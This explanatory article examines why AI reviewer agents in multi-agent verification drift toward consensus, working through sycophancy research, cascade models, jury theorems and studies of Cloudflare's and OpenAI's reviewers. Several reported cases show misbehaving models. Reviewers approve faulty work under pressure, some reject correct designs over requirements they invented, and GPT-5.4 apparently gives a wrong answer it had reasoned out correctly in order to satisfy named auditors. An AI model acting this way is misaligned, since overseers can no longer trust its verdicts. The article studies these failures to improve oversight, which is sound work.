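# Multi-agent verification: why AI reviewers drift toward consensus, and whether debate, red teams and prediction markets prevent it

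## What a second agent's approval is worth

In multi-agent verification, one AI agent writes an answer, a program or a plan, and one or more other agents check it and accept or reject it before anyone relies on it. An agent is a large language model (a program that produces text and code) running with its own instructions and usually with tools, such as for opening files or running tests. Developers build systems this way because models now write more than people have time to read. The check is useful only if the second agent's verdict depends on whether the work is right. A reviewer adds no information if it approves everything or repeats what another agent has already concluded.

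Code review is the most familiar setting. A colleague reads a programmer's proposed change to a shared program (a "merge request" or "pull request") before it goes in. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a system that gives the first reading to AI agents. When an engineer there opens a merge request, the system launches up to seven reviewers with narrow jobs, including security, performance, documentation and compliance with the company's engineering rules. Each works in its own session and grades its findings as critical, warning or suggestion. A coordinator running on a more capable model then merges duplicates, drops findings that look speculative or false, checks the source code where it is unsure, and makes one decision. A critical finding blocks the merge, but a single warning in an otherwise clean change does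 not, because Cloudflare wrote the rules with an explicit bias toward approval.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took under four minutes, and there were about 1.2 findings per review. Engineers used an override to force an approval on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%, the figure Cloudflare is proudest of. This low rate suggests that the reviewers seldom blocked engineers who urgently wanted to proceed. It is weak evidence of how many faults got through, because engineers have no need to use the override when the reviewers approve faulty code. Cloudflare says its reviewers struggle to catch poor architectural choices, damage to other systems that depend on the changed code, and bugs that appear only under particular timing.

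### Authors, reviewers and judges

The author agent produces the answer, code or plan under review. A reviewer is an agent that accepts or rejects that work. A judge, which may be an agent or a person, decides based on what other agents have argued or reported. Cloudflare's coordinator is a judge because it rules on the specialists' findings.

At Cloudflare the author is an engineer, with or without an AI assistant, while at OpenAI both author and reviewer can be AI. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer for Codex, the company's coding agent, in which author and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code by people. Trębacz and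 colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on its own model's code as on people's, though they call such comparisons practical proxies. A change after a comment is also weak evidence that the comment was right, because an author may comply with a mistaken reviewer.

Researchers use the word "debate" for two arrangements in which agents talk to each other before anyone decides. In peer discussion, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. In judged debate, agents argue for opposing answers, and a separate judge, who may know less than they do, makes the decision alone. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) describes both, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates them explicitly. Unlike debaters before a judge, agents in peer discussion also vote on the answer, so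 they can end a disagreement by giving in.

### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer's false acceptance rate is the share of faulty work that it accepts. Its false rejection rate is the share of sound work that it rejects. Neither rate is useful without the other, because a reviewer can get a false acceptance rate of zero by rejecting everything, or a false rejection rate of zero by accepting everything.

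Reviewers that have been tested fall at very different points between those extremes. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models a hardware specification and one design written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and asked them to judge the design without simulating it. Each of the 114 specifications had one correct design and one faulty one, and no model saw both together. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Models that rejected correct designs misapplied Verilog's rules or invented requirements that were not in the specification.

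Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Beyond Consensus*, where they asked 14 models to judge feedback that language models had written for students with broken Python programs. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved every item would have been right more than 92% of the time.

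These two experiments used different tasks and prompts, so they don't show that language models are naturally harsh or naturally lenient. An error rate applies to a model with a particular prompt on a particular kind of work, and changing the prompt alone can change it a lot. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether Python functions met their requirements. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct functions when it answered only yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it had to propose a fix as well. Its false acceptance rate fell from 2.4% to zero. But on the same tasks, Mistral Small became more lenient when it had to explain its answer, and stricter only when it also had to propose a fix. The order of the answer seems to matter too. Jin and Chen asked for the verdict before the explanation, whereas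 Mahmud found that weaker reviewers made far fewer wrong rejections when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

Operators also choose their errors on purpose. Trębacz and colleagues wanted each comment from the reviewer to be worth an engineer's time, which they express as maximizing

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where P is a probability and C a cost or, in the first term, a cost avoided. Engineers ignore a noisy reviewer, so the team accepted that theirs would miss somewhat more real faults in return for fewer false alarms. They also warn teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

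### Reviewer drift

Reviewer drift occurs when a reviewer becomes more likely to accept faulty work after exchanging messages with the author agent or with other reviewers, even though the messages contained no new evidence to justify the change. Its false acceptance rate after the exchange, f₁, is then higher than its rate on first reading, f₀.

A reviewer might object that a function fails when it receives an empty list, then withdraw the objection after the author agent points to the line that handles empty lists and the reviewer reads it. That exchange corrects a false rejection. If no such line exists and the reviewer withdraws just because the author agent says the code is fine, the reviewer has accepted faulty work for no reason. Both exchanges consist of an objection, a reply and an approval. An experimenter can tell them apart in aggregate by using work already known to be sound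 or faulty and measuring how often the reviewer wrongly rejects or wrongly approves it, before and after the exchange. If approval of sound work rises from 90% to 97% and approval of faulty work stays at 20%, the exchange has made the reviewer better. If approval of faulty work rises too, at least part of the change is that the reviewer has become more lenient.

A passing test, a relevant clause of the specification, or an argument that the reviewer can check step by step counts as new evidence, while repetition and a confident tone do not. Other reviewers' approval is harder to classify. Considering what other competent reviewers think can help a reviewer reach the right verdict, so there is some reason to give their opinions weight. But the system has already counted their approvals, and a further verdict based on them counts them a second time.

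Starting with low standards is a different fault. The models that Jain and colleagues tested each read the feedback and gave a verdict without discussing it with anyone. An engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, met the same leniency when building a system in which one agent wrote applications and another evaluated them. In early runs the evaluator identified real problems, decided they were minor, and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that differed from their own, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds until it graded reasonably. Rewriting the instructions this way makes a reviewer stricter at the start, but does not necessarily stop it from giving way under argument.

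Agreement alone doesn't show whether agents have drifted. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational agents with the same prior beliefs must agree once their conclusions are common knowledge, so good reasoners should often end in agreement. But in Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, agents who merely average one another's opinions also converge, whether or not the shared opinion is true. *TRACE* (2026) concludes from both results that agreement among language models, whose training data overlap heavily, deserves little weight unless new, checked evidence comes with it.

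### How much an approval adds

Bayes' rule gives the value of an approval exactly. Let s be the chance that a piece of work is sound before anyone reviews it, a the reviewer's approval rate for sound work, and f its approval rate for faulty work. After one approval, the chance that the work is sound is

s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·f).

If 700 of 1,000 pieces of work are sound, a reviewer that approves 90% of sound work and 20% of faulty work will approve 630 sound pieces and 60 faulty ones. An approved piece is therefore sound with probability 630/690, or 91.3%. Approval multiplies the odds that a piece is sound, which start at 7 to 3, by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

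The multiplier varies widely between real reviewers. Jain and colleagues' typical model approves roughly 96% of valid work and 75% of invalid work, which gives a multiplier of about 1.3. Its approval would raise the same 70% probability that the work is sound only to about 75%. GPT-4.1 in Mahmud's experiment approved 41.2% of correct designs and 1.8% of faulty ones. Its approval would raise the 70% to about 98%, because it approved designs so rarely, but its rejection would lower the 70% only to 58%.

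Each further approval multiplies the odds again, provided the reviewers' errors are independent. Errors are independent if, among faulty pieces, one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more likely, and the same holds among sound pieces. Good reviewers whose errors are independent still agree often, because they all respond to the quality of the work. Three independent approvals multiply the odds by 4.5 three times, a factor of about 91, and raise the chance that the work is sound to 99.5%.

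Suppose instead that the three reviewers share a single verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise. The probability that all three approve is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.8145 for a sound piece and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104 for a faulty one. The table applies the same arithmetic to the 1,000 pieces of work.

| Reviewers, all approving | Sound work approved (of 700) | Faulty work approved (of 300) | Chance that approved work is sound |
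|---|---|---|---|
| One | 630 | 60 | 91.3% |
| Three, independent | 510 | 2 | 99.5% |
| Three, sharing a verdict half the time | 570 | 31 | 94.8% |
| Ten, sharing a verdict half the time | 437 | 30 | 93.6% |
| Three, always sharing a verdict | 630 | 60 | 91.3% |

When the probability that approved work is sound falls from 99.5% to 94.8%, the risk that it is faulty grows about elevenfold. Three partly shared approvals are worth less than two independent ones, which would give 97.9%. Ten partly shared approvals are worth slightly less than three, because ten separate judgements would rarely all be favourable even for sound work, so a long unanimous run mostly indicates a single shared judgement.

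The assumption that copies of one model share half of their verdicts may be optimistic. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes of juries built from a single Qwen3 model. Keeping reviewers apart removes only part of this dependence. Strategize Your Career's *AI Wrote More Code. Who Reviews It?*, a software engineer's account of a similar review system, recommends that no reviewer see another's conclusions before inspecting the change, since the first files an agent opens shape what it later notices. This helps prevent copying, but the reviewers can still all be misled by the same specification or miss a kind of bug that the underlying model never notices. Cloudflare's seven specialists also look for different things, so a clean report from the documentation reviewer is hardly a second opinion on a security hole, and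 for many faults only one of the seven may be competent to judge.

Drift also makes each approval weaker evidence that the work is sound. If an exchange with the author agent raises the reviewer's approval rate for faulty work from 20% to 60%, while its rate for sound work stays at 90%, one approval raises the probability that the work is sound from 70% to 77.8%. Without drift, one approval would raise it to 91.3%.

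### Condorcet's jury theorem

Many systems take a majority vote instead of requiring every reviewer to approve. The classical argument for doing so is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. An odd number n of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

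P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P(n) rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. If p is below one half, P(n) falls toward 0, and the best jury is a single voter.

This is because two voters added to a jury can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote and both newcomers vote against it. A one-vote majority is right with probability p, the same as a single voter. The newcomers therefore turn a wrong one-vote majority into a right one with probability (1 − p)p², and a right one into a wrong one with probability p(1 − p)². The first change is more likely than the second exactly when p is greater than one half.

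A reviewer's chance of being right, p, differs between sound and faulty work, so the theorem applies to each separately. The reviewer in the earlier example is right on 90% of sound work and 80% of faulty work. If their errors are independent, a majority of three such reviewers wrongly rejects 2.8% of sound work, compared with 10% for a single reviewer, and wrongly accepts 10.4% of faulty work, compared with 20%.

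The requirement that voters be right more often than wrong can fail on the work that matters. Jain and colleagues tested 14 models, which were mostly right about valid feedback but mostly wrong about invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. When any four objections were enough to reject an item, the group caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed feedback that people had already labelled to find that four was the right number.

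Reviewers are not independent when they copy one another or share a blind spot. If the three reviewers in the example share a single verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, their majority accepts 15.2% of faulty work, about halfway between the rate for three independent reviewers and the 20% that one reviewer accepts alone. Adding more reviewers cannot bring the rate below 10%, because half the time they all give the same verdict, which is wrong on 20% of faulty work.

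## The argument that cooperative reviewers drift toward agreement

Reviewers built on the same model share some errors before they exchange a word. The argument for reviewer drift is that working together adds to these shared errors. It has four premises:

1. Language models are disposed to agree with whoever they are dealing with.
2. A reviewer that shares the goal of finishing the task gains from approving, because a rejection costs another round.
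3. Reviewers see other agents' verdicts before forming their own.
4. Many systems stop when everyone agrees, so agreement ends the search for faults.

If all four are true, faulty work becomes more likely to pass the longer the agents talk, even if nobody produces evidence that it is sound. But reviews can go wrong even if only some of the four are true. Reviewers with no tendency to please anyone can still settle on a wrong verdict if each sees what the others decided. And a system that stops at the first approval lets more faults through even if its reviewer never lowers its standards.

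### Why models might be disposed to agree

The usual explanation is training on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers take a model that has learned to predict text, ask people to compare pairs of its replies, fit a reward model that predicts which reply people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce replies that score well. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found, in preference data that Anthropic had collected, that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

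Even a small bias of this kind can grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this growth from the standard mathematics. Rewards are usually fitted so that the difference between two replies' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If people choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one in 60% of comparisons, the agreeing reply's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies each reply's probability by a factor proportional to e^(k × reward), where k measures how strongly training favors high rewards.

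In the simplest case, all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5ᵏ. A model that originally endorsed a user's false claim 30% of the time would do so 39% of the time at k = 1 and 76% of the time at k = 5, even though the people who compared the replies only slightly preferred agreement. The effect is weakest where the original model almost never endorses the claim, because training has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues also measured rewards across several models and datasets, and found that the difference in reward between agreeing and correcting replies predicted which way the model's behaviour moved.

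In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) dispute that this training is the cause. They gave small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) multiple-choice questions about history, government and philosophy. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own with more than 80% confidence. They then added arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, followed by a line stating that all three agreed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct switched to the wrong answer on about 76% of these questions.

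Kumarappan and Mujoo repeated the test on base models, which have learned only to predict text, and compared them with versions later trained to follow instructions. They covered four model families and three ways of presenting the pressure. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model switched at least as often as the trained version. Both exceptions came from the Mistral family. The largest difference they highlight is in Qwen, where the later training reduced switching from 92% of questions to 38% when the other models' answers appeared as if Qwen had written them itself.

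However, a base model may switch because its only task is to continue a document, not because it is sycophantic. When three speakers in the document have just agreed on answer A, A is a plausible continuation. Kumarappan and Mujoo have some evidence for a common mechanism, since the wrong answer overtakes the right one at nearly the same depth in the base and trained versions of Llama. But their prompt also forced an immediate choice by ending with "The correct answer is (". Without that ending, the trained Llama switched on 46% of questions. The models couldn't reason before answering, and the other models' arguments were written in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how a reviewer behaves when it can inspect the work and reply.

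Studies that follow a model through training also disagree about when the tendency begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that sycophancy is largely in place before preference training, after a model has learned to imitate example answers. For every model in the study, the four most sycophantic datasets belonged to that earlier stage. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. That training used pairs of replies generated by other models. The more sycophantic the models behind the preferred replies were relative to those behind the rejected ones, the more sycophantic OLMo became. Preference training can therefore teach agreement even when people don't reward it directly.

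Part of the conflict comes from measurement. A model may change its answer because a claim influenced it strongly or because it was not firmly committed to the answer. *Locating Sycophancy* argues that later training mostly changes how firmly a model holds its answer, which a simple rate of changed answers cannot distinguish from greater deference. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work finding that an answer suggested in the prompt begins to sway OLMo-2 very early in its initial training, whereas giving up a correct answer after a bare challenge is largely absent from base models and appears after later training. A reviewer that reads a colleague's approval has received a suggested answer, while one whose author agent replies "are you sure?" faces a bare challenge. If the two behaviours have different origins, better preference training might help reviewers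 withstand bare challenges but do little to reduce the influence of a colleague's approval.

The disposition to agree varies widely. The trained Qwen model changed its answer on fewer than 10% of questions when the three other models' arguments came in a user's message. Some of Mahmud's circuit reviewers were far too quick to reject when working alone. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 solutions to science problems for invalid shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged about 26% of them, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. GPT-5.2 flagged 35% of its own solutions and 42% of the others. But Claude and Gemini also flagged GPT-5.2's solutions less often than average, so these may have contained fewer shortcuts.

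*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) offers a different account of what instruction training teaches models, because the internal activity of the model it tested resembled conflict avoidance more closely than approval-seeking. This could matter for reviewers, since an exchange between two agents may have no user to please, but a rejection always creates a conflict.

### What a reviewer gains by approving

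The premise about incentives requires only that a reviewer's success depends on finishing, not that the reviewer is agreeable. Suppose a reviewer thinks some work has probability q of being faulty. Let c be the loss from rejecting the work and doing another round, and L the loss from letting a fault through. If another round always repairs the fault, the reviewer should reject when q × L is greater than c, which means when q is above c/L.

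With c = 1 and L = 20, the reviewer should reject anything that is more than 5% likely to be faulty. If its own score reflects only a tenth of the loss from a fault but the whole cost of another round, the threshold rises to 50%, and it does best to approve work that it considers 40% likely to be faulty. This standard is low from the first round, whereas a deadline can make the standard drift lower over time. If a rejection in the last permitted round makes the whole task fail, with a loss of 10, then even a reviewer that bears the full loss of 20 from a fault will approve anything less than 50% likely to be faulty. Its threshold rises from 5% in the first round to 50% in the last, even if the evidence stays the same.

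This premise has little empirical support. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) puts agents in a game that rewards agreement. They exchange proposed numbers and vote to stop once they think they have reached consensus. They win if, before a deadline, enough of them vote to stop and all the honest agents have proposed the same number. The instructions let them adopt another agent's number. But any honest agent's starting number counts as a valid answer, so giving way does not make an agent's answer less accurate, whereas a reviewer that gives way may accept a fault. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) observed early concessions in negotiations and suggests, as a possible explanation, that training models to be agreeable gives them a reason to concede too early. It does not test this explanation.

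A language model also doesn't get tired or lose free time when a review goes another round. The operator pays for the extra computation, and that cost affects the verdict only if the reviewer's instructions or training make it a factor. The premise applies most directly when developers train the author agent and reviewer together and reward both for completed tasks. It is weaker when the reviewer's instructions concern only the quality of the work, and developers can reverse the incentive by rewarding the reviewer for finding faults, as with red teams.

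Leniency alone is therefore weak evidence about incentives. A wish to finish would explain why the evaluator built at Anthropic dismissed real problems as minor, but so would a general disposition to agree or a poor sense of which problems are serious. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary how burdensome another round is while holding the work, the model and the other agents' opinions constant.

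### How early verdicts can decide the rest

Reviewers can also converge when each wants only to be right. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe people who decide one after another, each with some private information and able to see what earlier people chose. An informational cascade begins when a person's best option is to copy the earlier choices, whatever their own information suggests. One of their examples is a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. Because the referee cannot judge the paper's quality perfectly, the earlier rejection is a good reason to lean toward rejecting it too.

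Their basic model applies directly to reviewers. Suppose half of all work is sound, and each reviewer forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others' impressions. The reviewers announce their verdicts in turn. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them.

The first reviewer follows its own impression. If the second reviewer's impression matches the first verdict, it gives the same verdict. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced, and it tosses a coin. Two approvals in a row therefore occur with probability

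0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.595 for sound work, and

0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195 for faulty work.

Now suppose the third reviewer sees two approvals but has an unfavourable impression. The approvals multiply the odds that the work is sound by 0.595/0.195, or 3.05, and its own impression multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The resulting odds are 1.31 to 1, a 57% chance that the work is sound, so the third reviewer approves. It would also have approved with a favourable impression, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from its verdict. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also approves, as does every reviewer after it. Two rejections at the start lead to a run of rejections in the same way.

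If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third reviewer starts afresh. This happens 21% of the time for each pair, so the chance that no cascade has begun after ten reviewers is 0.21⁵, or 0.04%. The eventual cascade is wrong with probability

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

where p is the accuracy of each private impression. At p = 0.7 this is 0.39/1.58, or 24.7%. The table compares the last reviewer in a sequence with a majority vote among reviewers who never see one another's verdicts.

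| Number of reviewers | Last verdict in the sequence is wrong | Majority of independent reviewers is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 25.8% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 24.9% | 16.3% |
| 15 | 24.7% | 5.0% |

Three independent reviewers do better than a sequence of any length. Most reviewers in a sequence add no information, because once a cascade starts, their private impressions no longer affect their verdicts. Counting all 15 approvals as separate evidence would make the work seem almost certainly sound, when the approvals justify odds of only about 3 to 1.

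The 5% figure holds only if reviewers err independently, which copies of a model are unlikely to do. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor model backed a verdict on each claim, and a separate judge model ruled on the same claim. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict about three times in five, compared with one in three if they had chosen at random. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the errors measurably more independent, although the comparison covered only a few dozen claims. If 15 reviewers shared a single verdict half the time and judged independently otherwise, their majority would be wrong 17.5% of the time. Keeping reviewers apart would still help, but by much less than the table suggests.

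Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider people who can see earlier private signals as well as earlier choices. Contrary signals then accumulate, and enough of them will overturn a mistaken consensus. It is therefore safer for a reviewer to pass on the input that made a program fail than the word "rejected". A written explanation is at best a partial substitute for that input, because a model can write a fluent justification for a verdict it has copied.

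Because a cascade rests on so little information, it is also fragile. A public test that favoured "faulty" by 4 to 1 would be enough to reverse the verdict, whether two reviewers had approved or two hundred. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that arises because dissenters are punished, because people benefit from doing what others do, or because they prefer to conform. These kinds of conformity tend to survive small shocks. Giving reviewers who agree modest new evidence against their verdict could therefore help show why they agree. If they change the verdict, an early cascade is a plausible explanation, but if they keep it, the cause is probably something other than limited information.

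The people who design the system decide whether reviewers see each other's verdicts before giving their own. The experiments in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) give each agent a list of every other agent's opinion and ask it to reply only with the opinion it wants to support. In peer discussion, agents usually answer separately first, so they influence one another only from the second round. Cloudflare's specialist reviewers work in separate sessions, so a cascade among them is impossible, but the coordinator could still give too much weight to a finding that several of them share.

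### When deferring to others is reasonable

Every reviewer in a cascade behaves sensibly. A reviewer that ignored the others would be wrong 30% of the time, and following them reduces this to about 25%. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such reasoning "entirely rational" even for people who place no value on conformity. In the later review *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues also accept that watching others can pool information efficiently or stop learning altogether. Convergence therefore doesn't prove that any reviewer is at fault. The error may lie in the system, which treats copied verdicts as independent.

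An agent that defers for good reasons, however, should give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that whether one model did so depended on how the pressure was worded. When the other party only expressed doubt, the model abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 17.5 percentage points. When the other party stated an opinion, the model abandoned right answers more often, by 16.5 points.

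Kumarappan and Mujoo's results also suggest that Llama does not weigh reasons carefully. They showed Llama the answers of four other models and varied how many were wrong. When the answers arrived in a user's message, Llama switched to the wrong answer on fewer than 13% of questions if at least one model was right, and on 80% if all four were wrong. When the same answers appeared as Llama's own earlier messages, three wrong models out of four made it switch on 60%. Adding a correct answer protected Llama almost as well without a supporting argument as with one. Llama responded mainly to which models endorsed which answer, but arguments had some effect. In a user's message, three deliberately weak arguments for the wrong answer persuaded it on only 30% of questions, compared with 76% for persuasive ones.

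Agents may follow a majority even when neither option is better. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned each agent in a group one of two equally good options. At each step they picked one agent, showed it the other agents' current choices and asked it to choose again. In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, but agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

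For nearly every model, the chance of choosing an option followed the formula

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the share of the group holding that option minus the share holding the other. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. At β = 0 an agent chooses at random. At β = 1 an agent facing a 60–40 split joins the majority about 60% of the time, which is just enough to keep a small majority from shrinking. At β = 3.75 it joins 82% of the time, and the majority grows quickly. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the rest.

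To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, a group of N agents needs a majority force β above roughly (ln N)/2, or about 2 for 50 agents. This force usually weakens as groups grow, so each model has a group size beyond which consensus becomes unlikely: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test could coordinate in larger groups. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026. According to AlphaGalileo's press release about it, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, all ten models tested tended to follow the majority.

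This experiment shows that models can converge without exchanging reasons, but it can't tell us whether convergence reduces accuracy, because the two options were equally good and following the majority is a good way to coordinate in that case. A reviewer, however, has the work in front of it, and one of the possible verdicts is wrong.

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models system logs with enough evidence to answer without relying on anyone's opinion. Each model had to find an identifier by connecting three facts scattered through the logs, while the start of the prompt suggested a wrong identifier. The prompt also told the model that named auditor models would check its answer. In the conditions with two or more auditors, it added that they had all already agreed on the wrong identifier. Shehata and Li ran 22,500 trials with three models,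 using background text from three existing test sets.

Without auditors, no model adopted the wrong identifier in more than 2% of trials on any test set. When GPT-5.4 was told that two auditors had agreed on it, its accuracy fell from 100% to 23% on prompts built around software issues and to 43% on prompts built around general research tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell less, to 59% at its lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the auditors' answer, and its accuracy did not change. Announcing a consensus can thus override decisive evidence, but whether it does depends heavily on the model.

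The controls mostly point to consensus as the cause. Naming one auditor, without attributing an opinion to it, changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and test set. In the ninth, GPT-5.4 fell from 98% to 25% on prompts built around conversations. Announcing a consensus lowered its accuracy only a further 16 points, to 9%, so most of the decline on that test set needs another explanation. Accuracy also didn't fall steadily as auditors were added. On the software prompts, GPT-5.4 recovered to 37% with five auditors, though the mix of auditors changed along with their number.

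Shehata and Li also had another model grade the written reasoning. On the software prompts with two auditors, GPT-5.4's reasoning scored 0.68 out of 1, though only 23% of its answers were correct. They conclude that GPT-5.4 often worked out the right answer and then gave the wrong one to satisfy the auditors. But the score depends on how many of the three relevant facts the reasoning cited, so a high score doesn't prove that the model drew the correct conclusion from them.

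The auditors in this study were only names in a prompt. The model under test was in the position of an author awaiting review, so it had a motive, which a reviewer may lack, to anticipate its reviewers' opinion. The results apply most directly to a system in which an agent receives a summary of its colleagues' verdicts before doing its own work. They are weaker evidence of what happens when one agent tries to talk a reviewer out of a specific objection it has already raised.

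### When agreement ends the search

A system that stops at the reviewer's first approval can accept more faulty work even if the reviewer never drifts. The reviewer in the earlier example approves 90% of sound work and 20% of faulty work. If its errors are independent from one reading to the next, and the author agent resubmits rejected work unchanged with new assurances, faulty work has a 48.8% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing within three rounds and a 67.2% chance within five.

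This happens because approval ends the review, while rejected work can be resubmitted. Within three rounds, sound work passes 99.9% of the time and unsound work about half the time, so an eventual approval multiplies the odds that the work is sound by about 2, compared with 4.5 for approval on a single reading. If 70% of submissions are sound, 82.7% of those eventually approved are sound, compared with 91.3% of those approved after one reading. An outside observer would see objections followed by approvals, as with drift, even though the reviewer's standards stayed constant. The effect disappears if the reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same work, and it shrinks if the author agent repairs the faults between rounds.

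Rules of this kind are common in experiments with groups of agents. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) stops a discussion when the agents reach consensus or hit a length cap, and has extra rules for cases such as every agent declining to speak. One of its models reached full consensus in 96% of its runs. Stopping as soon as the agents agree will tend to raise that percentage, because a group that would have split again later is still counted as reaching consensus.

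Ending the review once reviewers agree also makes cascades harder to correct. A cascade would break if a later test or a better-informed reviewer supplied contrary evidence, but once the system has accepted the work, nothing prompts it to run more tests or add reviewers.

On the other hand, every review has to end at some point, and if reviewers give way under repeated pressure, ending early preserves the objections they still hold. Stopping at agreement is also reasonable when reviewers reached it separately. A designer can avoid the asymmetry without prolonging the discussion, for example by keeping each objection open until a test or a change to the work resolves it, regardless of what the reviewers later agree.

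## How convergence is measured, and what the measurements show

Experiments on convergence usually ask several agents the same question, show them one another's answers, and count how many change their own. An agent may change its answer for at least three reasons. It may conform, dropping its answer because the others gave a different one. It may find another agent's reasoning persuasive. Or it may be unstable, so that it would have changed its answer if asked again.

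The remedy depends on the cause. Keeping reviewers apart prevents conformity, but it doesn't help when a reviewer's verdict changes each time it reads the same code. Separation also keeps reviewers from seeing good objections they missed.

### Separating conformity, persuasion and instability

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* by having agents answer questions a second time under three conditions. Five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o first independently answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, for a total of 5,200 answers. Each copy then answered again in three separate runs, starting from its original answer each time. In one run it only reconsidered, in another it saw the other four answers without explanations, and in the third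 it saw those answers with the reasoning behind them.

The table sorts the 5,200 answers by the least information that was enough to change them.

| What it took to change the answer | Answers | Share | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' bare answers | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
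| Seeing peers' reasoning | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Nothing changed it | 1,687 | 32.4% | | | |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% | | | |

Counting every changed answer as conformity would have greatly overstated it. The copies changed 46.9% of their answers when they saw their peers' bare answers, but 55% of those changed answers also changed when the copies reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues therefore calculate conformity only among the 3,277 answers that the copies kept when reconsidering alone. The copies switched 29.3% of these to a peer's bare answer.

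Instability varies widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Instability also depends on the wording of the prompt. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The control is imperfect because each copy reconsidered alone only once. Some answers that stayed the same on that attempt would have changed on another, so the 29.3% probably still includes some instability.

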